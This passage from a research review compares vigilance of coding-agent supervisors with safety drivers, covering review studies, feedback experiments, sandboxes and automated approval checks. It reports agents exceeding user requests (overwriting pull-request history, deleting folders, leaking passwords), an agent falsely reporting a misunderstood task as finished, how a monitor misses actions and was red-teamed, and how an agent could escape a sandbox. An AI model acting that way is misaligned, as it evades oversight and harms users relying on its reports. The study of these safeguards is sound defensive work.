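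Developers seem to have reviewed AI-written code at least as closely as other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merging. The number of changes is therefore a better explanation for the thinner reviewing than misplaced trust in the agent. Company policy is another explanation, because late in the study the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

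These monthly figures can't show whether a reviewer comments less on the tenth pull request of an afternoon than on the first, so they can't be used to detect a vigilance decrement. Tiredness may have played some part, because developers worked slightly more. They were active one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent.

The company was an unusually favourable setting for AI tools, with no limits on use, so other firms may see smaller increases. Open-source projects show a related pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub and measured the share of pull requests formally reviewed by a person other than the author. That share stayed at about 80 percent for pull requests without traceable AI use but fell below 30 percent for those from contributors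 the paper calls "fleet operators".

Those contributors had a review rate of about 50 percent in early 2024, before the researchers detected any use of coding agents, so more than half of the gap between them and everyone else already existed. The further fall is consistent with reviewers having more code than they could handle, but the people who produce the most code may work on projects where nobody expects a review.

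AI reviewers could in principle take some of this load. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25 percent used it to decide which changes deserved attention. But 89 percent also checked whether the AI's comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, which gave them something else to supervise. Developers who used AI for review weren't more likely to report having no trouble with volume. The researchers think overloaded reviewers may be the ones who turn to AI, so the survey can't show whether it lightened their load.

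### What flat revert rates can and can't show

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly across the company, and individual developers' shares didn't rise after they started using AI. One might expect more reverts if reviewers were letting many more bad changes through. After an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within one or two weeks than to open a new feature.

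This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the extra code had regularly broken the product on the day it shipped, developers would have had to remove it, and the records would show the removals.

Reverts are much worse at revealing slow or hidden damage, because somebody has to notice a defect before reverting it. In an invented example, 4 percent of merged changes contain a serious defect, and developers notice and revert half of those changes, so the revert rate is 2 percent. Later, 8 percent contain a serious defect, but developers read less of the code and catch only a quarter of them. The revert rate is still 2 percent, but the share of changes with an unnoticed defect has risen from 2 percent to 6 percent.

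Developers may also repair a faulty change with a new one instead of reverting it, and code that is merely hard to maintain doesn't trigger a revert. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and that a growing number of pull requests dilutes the revert rate. A flat revert rate also doesn't show that the reviewers were as good as before, because the agents may have made fewer mistakes while the reviewers caught a smaller share of them. Better driving software can hide a decline in safety drivers' attention in the same way.

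### Filling the wait with more agents

A developer who has nothing to do while an agent runs can start another one. The closest equivalent for a driver is picking up a phone. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers who regularly ran several agents at once, usually because they would otherwise be idle while an agent worked. On average, they spent 45 percent of their coding time with several agents and 49 percent with one. They most commonly ran three at a time.

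Participants ran several agents at once to avoid boredom, but this quickly caused problems of its own. One participant with five or six agents running was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Another said that juggling different features would leave a brain "fried quickly". Participants absorbed in one session missed alerts from the others, and sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer without their knowledge. Questions and errors needed the fastest response, but participants missed them more often than other signals.

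A developer can't read everything that several coding agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for coding agents, while an average adult reads about 5. A single agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read, and three write about 19 to 26 times as fast. The developer has to choose what to look at, which recreates the conditions of the 1993 flight simulation, where people monitored the gauges well only if they had no other tasks.

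The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a record of each session and shows on one screen which agents are working, finished or stuck. They tested it with 16 people, most of them fairly new to parallel work. Each had 20 minutes for six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for six similar ones without it.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
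|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Effort of tracking agents, from 1 to 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help, from 1 to 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control, from 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

With ParallelPilot, participants completed tasks 63 percent faster and said they noticed far more of the moments when an agent needed them. They didn't feel clearly more in control, nor were they more likely to say that their interventions had put the agent back on course. With 16 people, the study could have been too small to detect an increase of about one point in perceived control. But when participants were asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

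Some participants thought ParallelPilot had made them less involved. One felt inclined to keep moving forward and was less likely to "deeply inspect" an agent's work. Two others said that switching between sessions by hand had made them reconstruct what each agent was doing, which helped them remember it. ParallelPilot had apparently removed some tedious work that kept them informed.

The speed gain is weak evidence about whether participants caught errors, because they didn't have to review the code and Long and colleagues didn't measure how accurately they verified it. The researchers checked only that each completed task corresponded to a real change in the code, so a developer could have finished all six tasks quickly and still missed serious defects.

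### How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers who study how people control robots have a formula for this, called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If an agent runs alone for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a developer's attention, the fan-out is (12 + 4)/4, or four agents, because each agent takes up 4 of the developer's every 16 minutes. The fan-out is lower when runs are short. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a developer who needs another 45 seconds to read each result can keep only two agents busy.

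Four agents is the maximum, because the formula assumes that the developer switches between agents instantly and that no two agents need attention at once. If the developer needs one minute to remember what an agent was doing, each visit takes 5 minutes and the fan-out falls to (12 + 5)/5, or 3.4, which in practice means three agents. If remembering takes 4 minutes, the fan-out falls to 2.5, or two agents in practice.

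Sometimes several agents also need attention at once. If all four finish together, the last one waits 12 minutes while the developer deals with the others. The table shows average waits from a standard queueing calculation, which assumes that run times and attention times vary randomly, with exponential distributions.

| Agents | Average wait if each visit takes 4 minutes | Average wait if switching adds 1 minute |
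|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 3 | 2.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 4 | 4.2 minutes | 6.2 minutes |

A developer who wants agents to wait less than 3 minutes on average can run three of them if switching between agents takes no time, but only two if each switch takes a minute. Even with four agents and instant switching, the developer has nothing to do about a fifth of the time, because requests arrive unevenly. The developer can therefore alternate between having too little work and having several requests at once in the same afternoon.

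A waiting agent only causes delay. The greater danger is that the developer keeps up by paying less attention to each agent. If each agent works alone for 12 minutes, a developer who goes from running four agents to six must cut each visit from 4 minutes to 2.4. The higher fan-out counts as better supervision under the formula, but the formula doesn't include the errors the developer would have caught in the other 1.6 minutes.

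Neglect time is also harder to measure for a coding agent than for a robot that has visibly hit a wall. An agent that has misunderstood its task may work for 40 minutes without asking anything and then report that it has finished. A developer who takes that silence to mean the work is going well will think the agent needs very little supervision, and may start a fifth agent.

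## How does feedback change what supervisors notice?

Feedback usually helps people notice more failures, but supervisors of cars and coding agents get little of the kind that helps. In vigilance experiments, participants hear or see which signals they caught and which they missed. Psychologists call this knowledge of results. Supervisors at work more often get an alert from the machine, such as a takeover request or a failed test, which points to a problem but doesn't show how well they were watching. After an undetected failure, they usually get no feedback, just as when everything has gone well.

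### Telling people what they caught and missed

In *Training for vigilance*, Szalma, Hancock and colleagues (2006) tested which results are worth giving people as feedback. They had 110 students watch a simulated chemical process for 30 minutes. A four-sided figure flashed up 30 times a minute, its corners showing pressure, temperature, inflow and outflow. About twice a minute, its shape indicated a dangerous combination, which the students had to report.

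A recorded voice told one group about its correct detections, another about its false alarms and another about its misses. A fourth group heard all three kinds of feedback. The fifth group heard only "saved" after each response, so these students learned nothing about their performance.

The group that received no feedback scored 0.81 on A′, a measure of sensitivity on which 1 is perfect. Feedback on correct detections raised the score to 0.89, while feedback on only misses or only false alarms didn't clearly help. The group that received all three kinds of feedback scored 0.92.

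In a 1985 experiment, Dittmar, Warm and Dember also found no benefit from telling people about their misses, though telling them about false alarms did help. One explanation is that people can connect "correct" or "false alarm" to something they just reacted to, but when they hear "miss", they had noticed nothing and the signal is already gone. A code reviewer can go back and read the missed line, so reporting misses may be more useful in code review than in the laboratory.

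The evidence against telling people about their misses is weak, though, because the four informed groups, with 22 people each, didn't differ clearly from one another. The benefit of full feedback is more convincing. That group had the highest A′ even though it was stricter about reporting signals, which tends to lower A′.

The stricter reporting could be a problem where failures are rare, because accurate feedback also shows people how rare failures are. The drivers who judged dashboard-camera footage got feedback after every clip but still showed the prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss hazards more often when they are rare.

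### Does feedback stop the decline?

Sensitivity didn't decline in the chemical task, so that experiment couldn't show whether feedback prevents a decline. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) used a harder task in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. Students watched for a zero among normal and backward Ds, each shown for 40 milliseconds. They had a ten-second pause after every 90 characters, or about a minute and a half. Half saw an accuracy score during the pause, and the others saw only a countdown.

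In the first experiment, 595 students did the task for nine minutes. Without scores, sensitivity fell by 0.60 standard deviations between the first and last blocks. With scores, it hardly changed, partly because performance jumped after the first score appeared. From the second block onwards, sensitivity fell by 0.50 without scores and 0.27 with them. In the second experiment, 99 students did the task for 18 minutes, and sensitivity fell by 1.09 without scores and 0.40 with them.

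Robison and colleagues write that feedback eliminated the decline in both experiments, but in their figures it cut the decline by about half or slightly more. The result is still hard to explain with depletion theory, because both groups had the same pauses and a score can't restore used-up resources. A defender of the theory could reply that feedback makes people try hard enough to offset the loss for a while.

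A third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit from feedback. These students did better on reasoning tests than the earlier participants, and when the researchers combined the data, feedback helped mainly people with lower reasoning scores. However, they looked for this pattern only after the third experiment found no benefit, and that experiment also used a different laboratory. It is therefore hard to predict how much periodic feedback scores would help experienced developers or trained safety drivers.

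### Does feedback inform people or motivate them?

The best evidence that feedback helps by motivating people comes from false feedback. In several older experiments that Robison and colleagues review, people improved when they received scores that they believed but that had nothing to do with their performance. They can't have learned anything about the signals from these scores.

The best evidence that feedback informs people, rather than only rewarding them, is that its benefit often lasts after the feedback stops. Soldiers who got feedback when they practised spotting improvised explosive devices did better on a later test without it, although their performance still declined during that test. If feedback worked only as a reward, the benefit should have disappeared when the feedback did.

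Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, favoured motivation over learning as an explanation after 14 experiments with about 600 US National Guard trainees. The trainees watched a ring of 20 lamps light up in sequence and reported any lamp that failed to light. Supervision by an officer was one of the three most effective conditions, but knowledge of results was not. Bergum and Lehr concluded that learning matters very little in simple tasks, which is plausible because recognising an unlit lamp takes little practice.

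In *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, Diaz and Hancock (2025) tried to separate the two explanations directly. Their 119 students watched two-digit numbers for 30 minutes and responded when the digits differed by no more than one. One group saw "hit", "miss" or "false alarm" along with their response time. Another saw a smiling face when they were right and an angry one when they were wrong. Three comparison groups saw neutral faces, the word "saved" or nothing.

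Only the group given detailed feedback responded faster than the group given none. Accuracy didn't differ between groups, and it improved during the session, so there was no decline in accuracy for feedback to prevent. Diaz and Hancock concluded that feedback works mainly through information, but the experiment doesn't separate information from motivation well. The expressive faces also gave information, since people could tell from a smile that they were right, and the students who saw those faces didn't report being more motivated than the others.

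Both explanations are probably right, but for different tasks. A driver already knows what a stopped lorry looks like, so feedback can do little more than encourage them to keep watching. A developer may not know which mistakes an agent tends to make, so they have more to learn from seeing the ones they missed.

### Six programming tasks with an agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six small programming tasks, in two rounds of three. A coding agent wrote the first version of each solution. In each round, one version was correct, one had an obvious error, such as returning nothing, and one had a silent defect. The obvious error caused a required check to fail, and a comment explained the problem. The version with the silent defect passed the check.

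Participants could read, edit and run the code, or ask the agent about it. They had to pass the check before moving on, but the instructions warned them that it covered only basic functionality. After the first round, they saw the results for their three solutions. The experiment therefore included all three situations: results, a signal from the machine, and no feedback.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable outcomes, or 39 percent. The rate was 57 percent for advanced programmers, 39 percent for intermediate ones and 17 percent for beginners, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People with more experience of AI agents did no better. Silent defects appeared in one task in three, which is probably far more often than in real work, so people might miss a larger share on the job.

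### How passing tests become proof

In one task, the agent had to add up each member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but its code ignored the refunds. The code correctly returns 50 dollars for a 50-dollar charge and a cancelled charge, but it also returns 50 dollars for a 50-dollar charge and a 50-dollar refund, which should total zero. Tests that don't include a refund would all pass, even if a developer ran 1,000 of them.

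A passing test shows only that the code worked in the cases tested. Developers can easily mistake it for proof that the code works in general, as did some of those interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues. One participant in the programming study ran the available tests and the required check, and said that when both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". Another asked the agent to write the tests. An agent that has misunderstood a requirement may write tests with the same misunderstanding, and its incorrect code will then pass them.

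A passing test result is still evidence that a change is correct, but its strength depends on how many defects the tests would catch. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 changes are defective and all the correct ones pass. If the tests catch eight of the defects, 92 changes pass and two of those, about 2 percent, are defective. If the tests catch only two, 98 changes pass and eight, about 8 percent, are defective. The developer sees the same passing result either way. In the experiment, half of the agent's first versions that passed were defective.

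Participants did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, but much of this extra work couldn't have revealed the defect. In 23 tasks, their only extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, they investigated a plausible risk that wasn't the problem. In five more, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it.

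Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The longer time includes fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking catches more defects.

### Confident and wrong

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 missed defects with valid ratings (79 percent). In the first round, confidence averaged 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for resolved ones, so asking participants how sure they were would have revealed almost nothing about whether the code was right.

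Asking supervisors how thoroughly they had checked would have been more useful. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they resolved the defect. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have convinced them they had been thorough.

### What changed after people saw their results

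Participants resolved 27.8 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51.4 percent in the second, after seeing their results. They didn't check more often, but they checked better:

| Silent-defect tasks in which participants | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
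| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved the defect by any route | 10 | 18 |

Some tasks were much harder than others, with resolution rates from 8 to 75 percent. After Dissanayake and colleagues accounted for this, the improvements in recognising and resolving defects were still clear, but the increases in relevant checks and in evidence were not.

Participants may have improved because they saw their results, but practice could also explain the improvement. All of them saw their results, and by the second round they had also spent three tasks learning how the agent and the interface worked. A study separating the two explanations would need some participants to do the second round without seeing their results.

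The results also gave one participant a clue about the study's design. After failing a task, the participant decided that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. A developer whose recent work has all turned out well would instead expect few problems, so accurate feedback on a reliable agent could make people check less.

The study also cannot show whether vigilance declined. The session was too short and included only two silent defects per person, and improvement through practice could have hidden any decline.

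### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

In the experiment, visible failures made no overall difference to how many silent defects participants resolved. They resolved 39 percent of those that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40 percent of those that came after it. A failed check might still make a developer suspicious of the agent's next piece of work. One person in the researchers' earlier interviews said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it".

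That comparison is partly confounded because each person saw the three kinds of code in the same order in both rounds. By the second round, even people who saw the silent defect before the visible failure had already seen a visible failure in the first. So half of the "before" group had already had the experience whose effect the comparison was meant to test.

Timing seemed to matter more. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects, or 50 percent, when the defect came directly after a visible failure. They resolved only 1 of 11, or 9.1 percent, when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful and that one success is enough to undo this. (These counts add up to 13 of 35, or 37 percent, instead of the 40 percent they report overall, but one defect more or less doesn't affect the argument.)

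If the extra care had simply worn off, detection should have returned to about 39 percent, the rate before a visible failure, rather than falling to 9.1 percent. Something else probably lowered it. Only six people contributed to the 9.1 percent figure, and they may have been weaker programmers. Their silent defect also always came last in the round, when they may have been tired or eager to finish. The difference in timing remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but the sample is still small, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

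### How long does it take to find out?

In these experiments, people learned their results within a second or two, after a minute and a half, or after three short tasks. Supervisors may wait much longer, and none of the experiments tested feedback that took weeks.

A driver who misses a hazard may crash at once, and this feedback is unmistakable but comes too late to help. Far more often nothing happens, because the car brakes in time or another driver swerves. Suppose a driver glances away 20 times a day, and one of every 50,000 such glances coincides with a hazard the car can't handle. On average, almost seven years will pass before looking away causes trouble, and until then it will seem safe.

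Even an attentive driver gets unclear feedback. If they brake for a stopped lorry, they usually can't find out whether the car would have braked by itself, so they can't learn much about when the car needs help.

Developers get quick, clear feedback on some failures. They see a failed test within minutes and usually notice soon if an agent has deleted a folder, but they may never find out that a password has leaked.

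A silent defect in merged code can take weeks to surface. A billing error might go unnoticed until a customer complains about a missing refund, and a different developer might fix it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer would merge about 60 more changes in six weeks. By then, the person who approved the faulty change may not remember what they checked or why they thought it was safe.

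It is easier to give feedback to developers than to drivers because a project's history usually records who approved each change. A team can trace a defect back to its review and show the reviewer the line they missed. A driver's missed hazard leaves no such record unless a camera captured both the road and the driver's eyes.

Developers will overestimate how well they check until the defects they missed are discovered. Suppose a developer reviews 100 changes, 10 of which contain silent defects, and catches four of the defects, about the same rate as in the experiment. At first, the developer knows of only those four and appears to have caught every defect. If two of the other six surface within a month, the developer appears to have caught four of six, or 67 percent, when the true rate is 40 percent.

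## Which remedies have been tested, and do they work?

Several remedies have reduced lapses in tests, but the largest improvement came from automating decisions rather than making people more attentive. In a simulated drive, eight short spoken questions cut the share of hazards people missed from 5.5 to 2 percent. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, an automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous ones, while people blocked 13.6 percent. Neither test took place during real driving or programming work.

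### Rest and rotation

Rest is the oldest remedy. A half-hour break restored detection among Mackworth's observers, and Helton and Russell found that complete rest helped more than a change of task. Very short breaks may not be enough. Students in Robison's experiments paused for ten seconds every 90 seconds, but those who weren't shown their scores still got worse.

Longer breaks for safety drivers are expensive. If a driver rests for half an hour after every half-hour watch, the company needs two people per car, as Uber had before it cut back to one. A developer can take a break at any time because a coding agent will wait.

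*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes enforced breaks for people who oversee AI agents, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and shifts for long-running tasks. It draws on research in other fields but doesn't test these measures. Rotation would also help developers keep the coding skill they need to judge an agent's work.

Breaks can only undo a decline, so they would have done little for Anthropic's testers, who performed badly almost from the start.

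### Eight questions in 45 minutes

An extra task might keep a bored supervisor awake, or it might use up attention the supervisor needs. To test this, Mishler and Chen had 117 students watch a 45-minute video of a drive in a partly automated car. An oncoming vehicle passed every two seconds, and the students had to press the space bar when one crossed the centre line. Of the 1,350 vehicles, 68 crossed it.

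Some students only watched. Others also answered eight spoken yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The rest answered eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour.

Students who answered general-knowledge questions detected 98 percent of the hazards and missed 1.4 per drive, while the other two groups detected about 94.5 percent and missed 3.7. The difference was clear only in the second half of the drive. Responses slowed by nearly a tenth of a second over the drive, and the questions didn't clearly prevent the slowing.

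Mishler and Chen suggest that the road questions failed because they drew the students' eyes to signs on the right, while the hazards came from the oncoming lane. The benefit of being more engaged may have roughly offset the harm of looking away. This raises some doubt about the suggestion in Waymo's framework to ask safety drivers about current driving conditions, although Waymo also uses the answers to detect fatigue.

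The experiment did not test whether the questions make students miss hazards, because no question coincided with one. If each question and answer took five seconds, they would take 40 seconds in total. With a hazard every 40 seconds on average, one would fall during a question. If students always missed that hazard, the benefit would shrink from 2.3 hazards per drive to about 1.3. The questions would still be worthwhile, but a longer or more absorbing task might not be.

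Earlier studies that Mishler and Chen review fit this pattern. The added tasks that helped were mostly short and infrequent. A brief voice task every 15 minutes improved performance in a long simulated truck drive, and clicking on each aircraft as it entered the airspace eliminated the decline in vigilance in an air traffic control task. Tasks that ran continuously during monitoring and taxed people's memory made the decline worse.

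This remedy suits drivers better than developers, who often fill the time while an agent runs with other work anyway.

### A conversation with the car

A voice agent could ask such questions and adapt them to the driver. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a study of 40 people who rode for about 50 minutes in a Level 3 prototype on a closed track. For the first half hour, participants watched videos and dealt with three takeover requests. They then rode seven three-minute laps with nothing to do. On the sixth lap, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 talked to 25 of them for two minutes, asking, for example, whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 rode in silence.

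Before the conversation, average sleepiness across all 40 people had risen from 3.2 to 4.3 on the nine-point scale. Afterwards, those who had talked to the agent felt less sleepy than before and less sleepy than those who had ridden in silence. But a score of 4.3 still means fairly alert, and Waymo suggests its safety drivers consider a break at 6.

Participants gave the second rating at the start of the next lap, so the benefit may have lasted only a minute or two. They also knew the study was about a conversational agent, which could have influenced how awake they said they felt. The silent group heard no chime, music or other interruption, so the study can't show whether conversation works better than other sounds.

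None of the participants had to watch the road. Cockram and colleagues don't report how well the participants handled the takeover request at the end, but they describe an earlier simulator study in which a voice agent spoke every three minutes during a 30-minute Level 3 drive. Drivers with the agent were less sleepy and 39 percent more likely to take over successfully. For example, if half of drivers succeeded without the agent, about 70 percent would succeed with it.

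Nearly everyone who tried the agent on the track said it woke them up, but some found it dull, and some said it made focusing on the road harder. One person touched the steering wheel when it first spoke, then relaxed on realising it wasn't a takeover request.

### Alerts for drivers who look away

Driver monitoring is meant to detect and interrupt inattention. A car can check whether the driver is holding the wheel, or use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head. If the driver doesn't respond to the first alert, the system can use a stronger one, call for help or stop the car.

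Checking whether drivers are holding the wheel is the weaker method, since they can hold it with one hand and look at a phone in the other. In the four-week Volvo study, the group with the more urgent warnings to hold the wheel was also the most distracted, though it differed from the other groups in other ways, so the warnings may not explain the distraction.

A camera could have detected the behaviour that led to the Tempe crash. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact. If an alert had sounded after three seconds, the car, travelling at a steady 44 mph, would have been about 59 metres from Herzberg. If Vasquez had taken 1.5 seconds to look up, see her and brake, about 30 metres would have remained, which is just enough to stop, since hard braking on a dry road takes about 28 metres. If the alert had sounded after four seconds, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35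 mph.

It is therefore very important to keep the delay before an alert short, but a shorter delay also produces more alerts. In the three minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down seven times for at least three seconds each. A driver who hears a chime that often may get used to it, so the system also needs a consequence that the driver can't ignore. Uber's later system sent a report to a supervisor, which could have revealed the problem on an earlier trip.

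Cameras that monitor gaze work better against phone use than against mind-wandering, because a driver can face the road while thinking about something else. The students in Mishler and Chen's experiment had only one screen to watch and still missed more hazards over time. If most of them were facing the screen, a system that checks only gaze direction would have classed those students as attentive.

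### Planted failures

Supervisors who rarely see real failures could practise on fake ones. Airport X-ray systems can insert images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage, which gives screeners something to look for and shows which screeners find them. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an AI agent's output. Missing one would trigger a break, a rotation or retraining for the supervisor.

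A coding tool could do this safely by changing only the displayed text of a prompt, as Anthropic did in its experiment. A team could also plant a faulty line in a code review, provided the software removes the line before anyone merges the change.

Planted failures could help by making failures less rare, by giving supervisors feedback, or by measuring how well they check. Making failures less rare is difficult with approval prompts. If a developer sees 200 prompts a week and one in 1,000 is dangerous, adding two fake dangerous prompts a week would raise prevalence from 0.1 to about 1.1 percent. People in Wolfe's experiment still missed 30 percent of the tools at 1 percent prevalence. Reaching 10 percent would take about 22 fakes a week, and the developer would start to resent them.

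Feedback is more promising. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved almost twice as many silent defects after seeing their own results, though practice may explain some of the gain. A team could give the same kind of feedback within a day by planting defects.

Planted failures also need to resemble real ones. If every planted failure is an obvious attempt to delete a database, developers will learn to spot those attempts and may still approve a command that quietly sends a password elsewhere.

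### Measuring the quality of oversight

Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking how long people take to review, how often they disagree with the agent, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. If review time falls but approvals don't change, someone may have stopped reading. Auditors could also re-examine a sample of past decisions.

Most of these signs are ambiguous. A developer may review faster because the code is familiar, and may disagree less because the agent has improved. Planted errors are better evidence because the right answer is known, but measuring one person takes many of them. If a developer catches 12 of 20 planted errors in a month, their true catch rate could be from 36 to 81 percent. For a team that catches 120 of 200, the margin is about 7 points either way.

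Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge other problems with measurement. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the data to judge performance. People may also learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing carefully. If an employer sets a minimum review time, a developer can open the changes and do something else until the time has passed.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a company that builds agents treats every approval, even a careless one, as a sign of good work, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then find problems even harder to notice.

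### Sandboxes

Coding tools can also require attention less often by running the agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where it can work freely within set limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one in which the agent can change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both limits on the agent and on any program it starts.

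The limits on an agent's internet access and file access depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted internet access could send out any private keys it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then reach the internet.

Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, says its sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. Both figures are self-reported, and they measure interruptions, not safety. They also don't show which sandbox is better, because one counts permission prompts and the other counts how often agents stop.

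A sandbox mainly limits damage outside it. The agent can still delete work in folders it is allowed to change, or write a billing function that ignores refunds. Developers also have to configure access for new tools, so a tight sandbox takes more effort to maintain than turning off permission prompts.

### Automated approval

A coding tool can use a second AI model, instead of the developer, to check the agent's actions. Anthropic introduced such a check, called auto mode, in March 2026, and in August began making it the default for many users. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so persuasive wording in those explanations can't influence it. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass determines whether to block it.

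In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 8 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a developer's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the pull request's history.

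People blocked only 13.6 percent of the planted commands, far fewer than the check, which missed 116 of 1,053. They would also have made a poor backup, because Anthropic reports that the testers blocked six of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 5 percent. This lower rate suggests that those commands were also harder for people to recognise.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. But users mostly chose their own mode, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, they would contain more serious harm per session overall.

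An outside firm, Apollo Research, attacked the check with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across the attacks, including some that Anthropic had never seen. This is evidence that an automated check can be tested and improved, which is much harder to do with a tired developer's vigilance.

These results favour the automated check only when it is compared with people as they usually behave. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

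### Check-ins at milestones

Another option is for the agent to check in with the user at a few important points in a task. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who used coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites a study of 48 people in which 81 percent preferred checkpoints during the task to a single confirmation at the end.

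These are preferences, so they don't show that developers catch more errors at milestones. They may well, since Claude Code users reject far more plans than individual permission requests. But a milestone check can come too late if the agent has already deleted something.

Shukla and colleagues built a tool that learns when to request a developer's approval. It requests approval less often for parts of a project where the developer has repeatedly approved changes, and more often after refusals. They tested it with two simulated developers, one cautious and one permissive, on tasks with 11 file changes. A separate AI model classified four of the changes as ones the cautious developer needed to see. The tool requested approval for six changes, including all four of these. Claude Code, given the same preferences in an instruction file, requested approval for two of the four.

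Learning from approvals could fail badly with real developers. The tool treats an approval rate of at least 90 percent as a sign that someone wants fewer check-ins. The average rate in Claude Code was already 93 percent, and that included people who had stopped reading what they approved. A tool trained on their clicks would treat habitual approval as trust and prompt them even less often.

### Rules that users write in advance

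Users can also decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan compared three ways of handling permissions in the 18-action simulated day, which included seven actions that the user hadn't requested. Some participants reviewed every action. Others saw only the actions that an AI model referred to them. The rest set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

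| | Approve every action | AI model decides what to ask | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

User-written rules reduced the number of approval prompts but also let more unrequested actions through. After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than people who had to approve each action (95 percent interval, 8 to 32 points). People with rules didn't reliably save time, and they felt no less in control.

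The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This postponed most decisions until the prompts appeared, and participants then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. "Never" rules worked as intended and blocked 31 actions automatically, but participants set only 16 such rules.

Some approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which is outside the assigned task but hardly dangerous. The experiment wasn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. None of the participants worked in software, so developers might write stricter rules. The result is still a reason not to assume that people will use a permission system as its designer intended.

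### Fewer requests, more unseen actions

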